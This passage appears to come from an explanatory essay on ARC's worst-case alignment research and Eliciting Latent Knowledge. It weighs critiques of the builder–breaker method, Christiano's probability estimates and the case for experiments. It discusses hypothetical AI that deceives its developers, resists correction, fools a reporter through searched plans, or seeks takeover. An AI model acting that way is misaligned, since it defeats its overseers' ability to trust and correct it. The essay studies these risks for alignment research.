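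Another reader objected in 2022 that ARC was excluding the most promising directions. The reader argued that many possible models fit the training data, so something about a model's structure has to narrow the choice, and a method that must work for every structure cannot rely on any particular one. ARC could answer that developers choose the architecture and may use whatever structure they build into it. The objection applies to structure that training happens to produce, which ARC won't rely on until someone shows that it has to be there.

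### Does training work against its developers?

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gives a more specific reason to worry about false rejections. He distinguishes being optimised against from choosing among options that happen to be mostly bad. A misaligned AI looks for any weakness its developers left, so fixing only some of them achieves little. Gradient descent doesn't search for misaligned models, so if some could pass through training, what matters is how common they are, "not whether they exist at all".

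ARC's rule ignores how likely a failure is. If one training strategy produced a human simulator in one run out of 1,000 and another in one run out of two, ARC would reject both, because both have a plausible failure. But a developer with no better option should use the safer one. Another critic wanted to rank ELK proposals by how much each was likely to reduce the chance of misalignment.

Ranking them requires knowing their failure rates. The human simulator gives the same answers as the direct translator on everything humans can label, so developers can't estimate how often training produces it by counting bad runs. They would have to reason about what training favours or rely on experiments where someone knows the hidden answer. Shlegeris's distinction shows that the worst case may be the wrong standard for a decision, but it doesn't provide the failure rates that a better standard would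 require.

The SmartVault AI's search for plans does work against the reporter, because it looks through many action sequences for one that gets a good evaluation. If one plan in a billion makes the reporter wrongly answer that the diamond is safe, and that plan scores better than plans that really keep it safe, a powerful search may well find it. So a worst-case standard is easier to justify for plans than for the outcomes of training.

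### From simple minds to messy ones

Many of ARC's rejections rely on simple imaginary predictors, such as one that does inference in a Bayes net. If real networks differ in ways that matter, these rejections may be wrong. Christiano doubts that a technique that fails on simple cognition will work on complex cognition, since he has not seen an alignment scheme that relies on complexity to work.

He supports this by arguing that a bigger and messier model is more likely to have *some* part with a given desirable property, but less likely to have the property in *every* part. If each part has an independent 90 percent chance of being understandable, a model with 10 parts has about a 35 percent chance of being fully understandable. With 100 parts, that chance falls to about 0.003 percent, though at least one part is almost certain to be understandable.

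This is a good argument against schemes that have to understand everything, but it is weaker against a scheme that needs only one revealing part, such as a probe that looks for a single trace of the truth. Cooney and colleagues, for instance, found prompted lies easier to detect in more capable models, though this may not hold for models that have learnt to conceal something.

ARC's algorithm for random networks is another partial exception to Christiano's claim. It becomes more accurate as the layers get wider, so a researcher who tested it only on very narrow networks might have dismissed it. But width is not the same as complex reasoning, and random networks are untrained, so the claim could still hold for trained models.

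He considers the opposite failure more plausible, where a scheme works for simple cognition but fails for complex cognition. His method therefore solves the simple case first and then moves on to more complex ones. This guards against accepting a scheme that works only in simple cases, but a scheme that works only for complex cognition would still be wrongly rejected in the first round.

### Is the problem solvable at all?

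If no strategy works in the worst case, the game will reject them all, including the best one developers could have used. Christiano thinks the problem may be solvable whatever the empirical facts are, because his intuition that developers can prevent deception doesn't seem to depend on those facts.

An early version of *My research methodology* used the term egregious misalignment for an AI that deceives its developers and resists correction. It called this "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objected in a comment that strong optimisation produces deception by default. He found the description bizarre and feared that newcomers would conclude that an AI becomes dangerous only if someone adds unusual code to it.

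Christiano reworded the passage because two people had found it confusing, but he kept his view. He argued that even if optimising almost anything would lead to a certain result, people's attempts to build useful AI need not lead to it. He added that most of his overall optimism came from elsewhere. He estimated that new alignment techniques might remove 25 to 50 percent of the total risk, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky more about whether improvised measures would keep working until early AI systems had completely changed the situation. His hope that they would depends on how AI develops, so his general optimism involves an empirical judgment even where his research method tries to avoid one.

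Another commenter, comparing AI with bridges, said that most possible bridge designs would fall down, yet anyone who bet that newly finished bridges would stand could consistently win money. Someone replied that this works only because people can design a bridge that stands, and nobody can do the same for AI. Christiano conceded that if someone asked whether a bridge could stand even in the worst case, he would ask why that should be possible. He feels differently about code he has written himself that starts searching for ingenious ways to kill him, which seems to him an avoidable mistake.

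The intuition supports less than ARC needs, because preventing a failure can be possible but take more resources than any developer would spend. ARC wants a solution that takes only slightly more resources than the unaligned benchmark. Christiano's other reasons include his own progress over the previous ten years and the tendency of theoretical problems to have either a solution or a clear explanation of why none exists. He acknowledges that worst-case alignment could be as hard as P versus NP, but would still think it worth working on.

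Believing that a solution exists is a bet that the research will succeed. The bet becomes more dangerous if people expect ARC to succeed and so put off other safety work, which Christiano explicitly advises against.

### The odds and the record

Christiano has attached numbers to several of these hopes, which makes it possible to compare them with what happened.

| When | Claim | Stated chance |
|---|---|---|
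| 2021 | ARC's kind of research can find an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story | 25–50% |
| 2021 | No big theoretical insight is coming, and only empirical work matters | About 50% |
| 2021 | ELK has a worst-case solution | About 50% |
| 2026 | Explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than finding it | Below 50% |
| 2026 | ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI | About 10% |

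The 2021 estimates are only loosely consistent with each other. If there is a 50 percent chance that no big insight is coming, a 50 percent chance of finding a strategy requires success in nearly every case where an insight does come, unless a strategy needs no big insight. Christiano himself said it would be crazy to be confident on the basis of such intuitions. The 10 percent estimate is not directly comparable to the earlier ones because it requires methods that work on trained models and sets a deadline.

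In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that within a year they would make significant progress towards either solving the problem or clearly understanding why it is hard. In early 2022, after about nine months of work, an ARC researcher wrote that no simple trick would solve the problem but that no core obstruction had appeared. The researcher saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case.

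By the end of that year ARC had neither a strategy for solving ELK nor an argument that none exists. It had a new plan based on explanations, and a possible reason why the problem is hard: there may be no efficient test that can tell tampering from the normal mechanism. Whether this counts as significant progress is debatable. ARC then spent 2023 to 2026 on the no-coincidence conjecture, the matching sampling principle and algorithms for random networks, while ELK remained unsolved.

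Five years without ARC finding a solution should somewhat lower confidence that one exists. Someone who began with a 50 percent chance that a solution exists, and gave ARC a 60 percent chance of finding it within five years if it does, should now put the chance that it exists at about 29 percent. The drop should be smaller if one thinks ARC spent most of that time building tools rather than looking for ELK strategies.

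People who know the work well have drawn opposite conclusions. Matolcsi explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he became sceptical. Christiano, who knows Matolcsi's objections, returned in 2026 and called ARC's plan "an ambitious bet that attacks the core difficulties in alignment head-on". He estimates that the next few years of ARC's work would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. The research can be worth doing even if it is unlikely to succeed, but that doesn't make a proposal that survives the builder–breaker method any safer to use.

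### The case for starting with experiments

Christiano's own estimates support doing experiments. If there is a 50 percent chance that theory will produce no big insight, researchers shouldn't wait for one. In 2021 he wanted theoretical and applied work to proceed in parallel, because teams need practice at making alignment techniques work, and because experiments may reveal unknown problems, or facts that make alignment easier. He expected applied work to eventually receive orders of magnitude more investment than theory, even if researchers found a very good algorithm on paper.

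Experiments can also correct false rejections, which the game by itself cannot do. Once a breaker has described a plausible failure, more thought can show that the description is inconsistent, but only evidence about real models can show that a consistent failure is rare. If it is rare, the strategy may still be worth using alongside others, as long as developers remember what they are assuming.

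A defender of theory can reply that today's models may not show the failures that matter, or may show them too late. In 2026 Christiano doubted that seeing current methods fail would do much to inspire better ones. He thought the main difference between a model that hacks a website for a reward and one that tries to take over a government could be how capable it is. If current methods did fail, he expected people to have months or years to find a replacement and little attention to spare, so he wanted some of the thinking done beforehand.

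He has nevertheless moved towards the experimenters' view. He now believes that building scientific understanding should be the large majority of alignment work, and that he underrated it in 2016. He presents ARC's plan as a backup for the 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Shlegeris describes a similar reason for working on bad scenarios, that effort does the most good where the outcome is in doubt. If progress raises the chance of success along an S-shaped logistic curve, a small advance helps about 25 times as much when that chance is 50 percent as when it is 1 or 99 percent.
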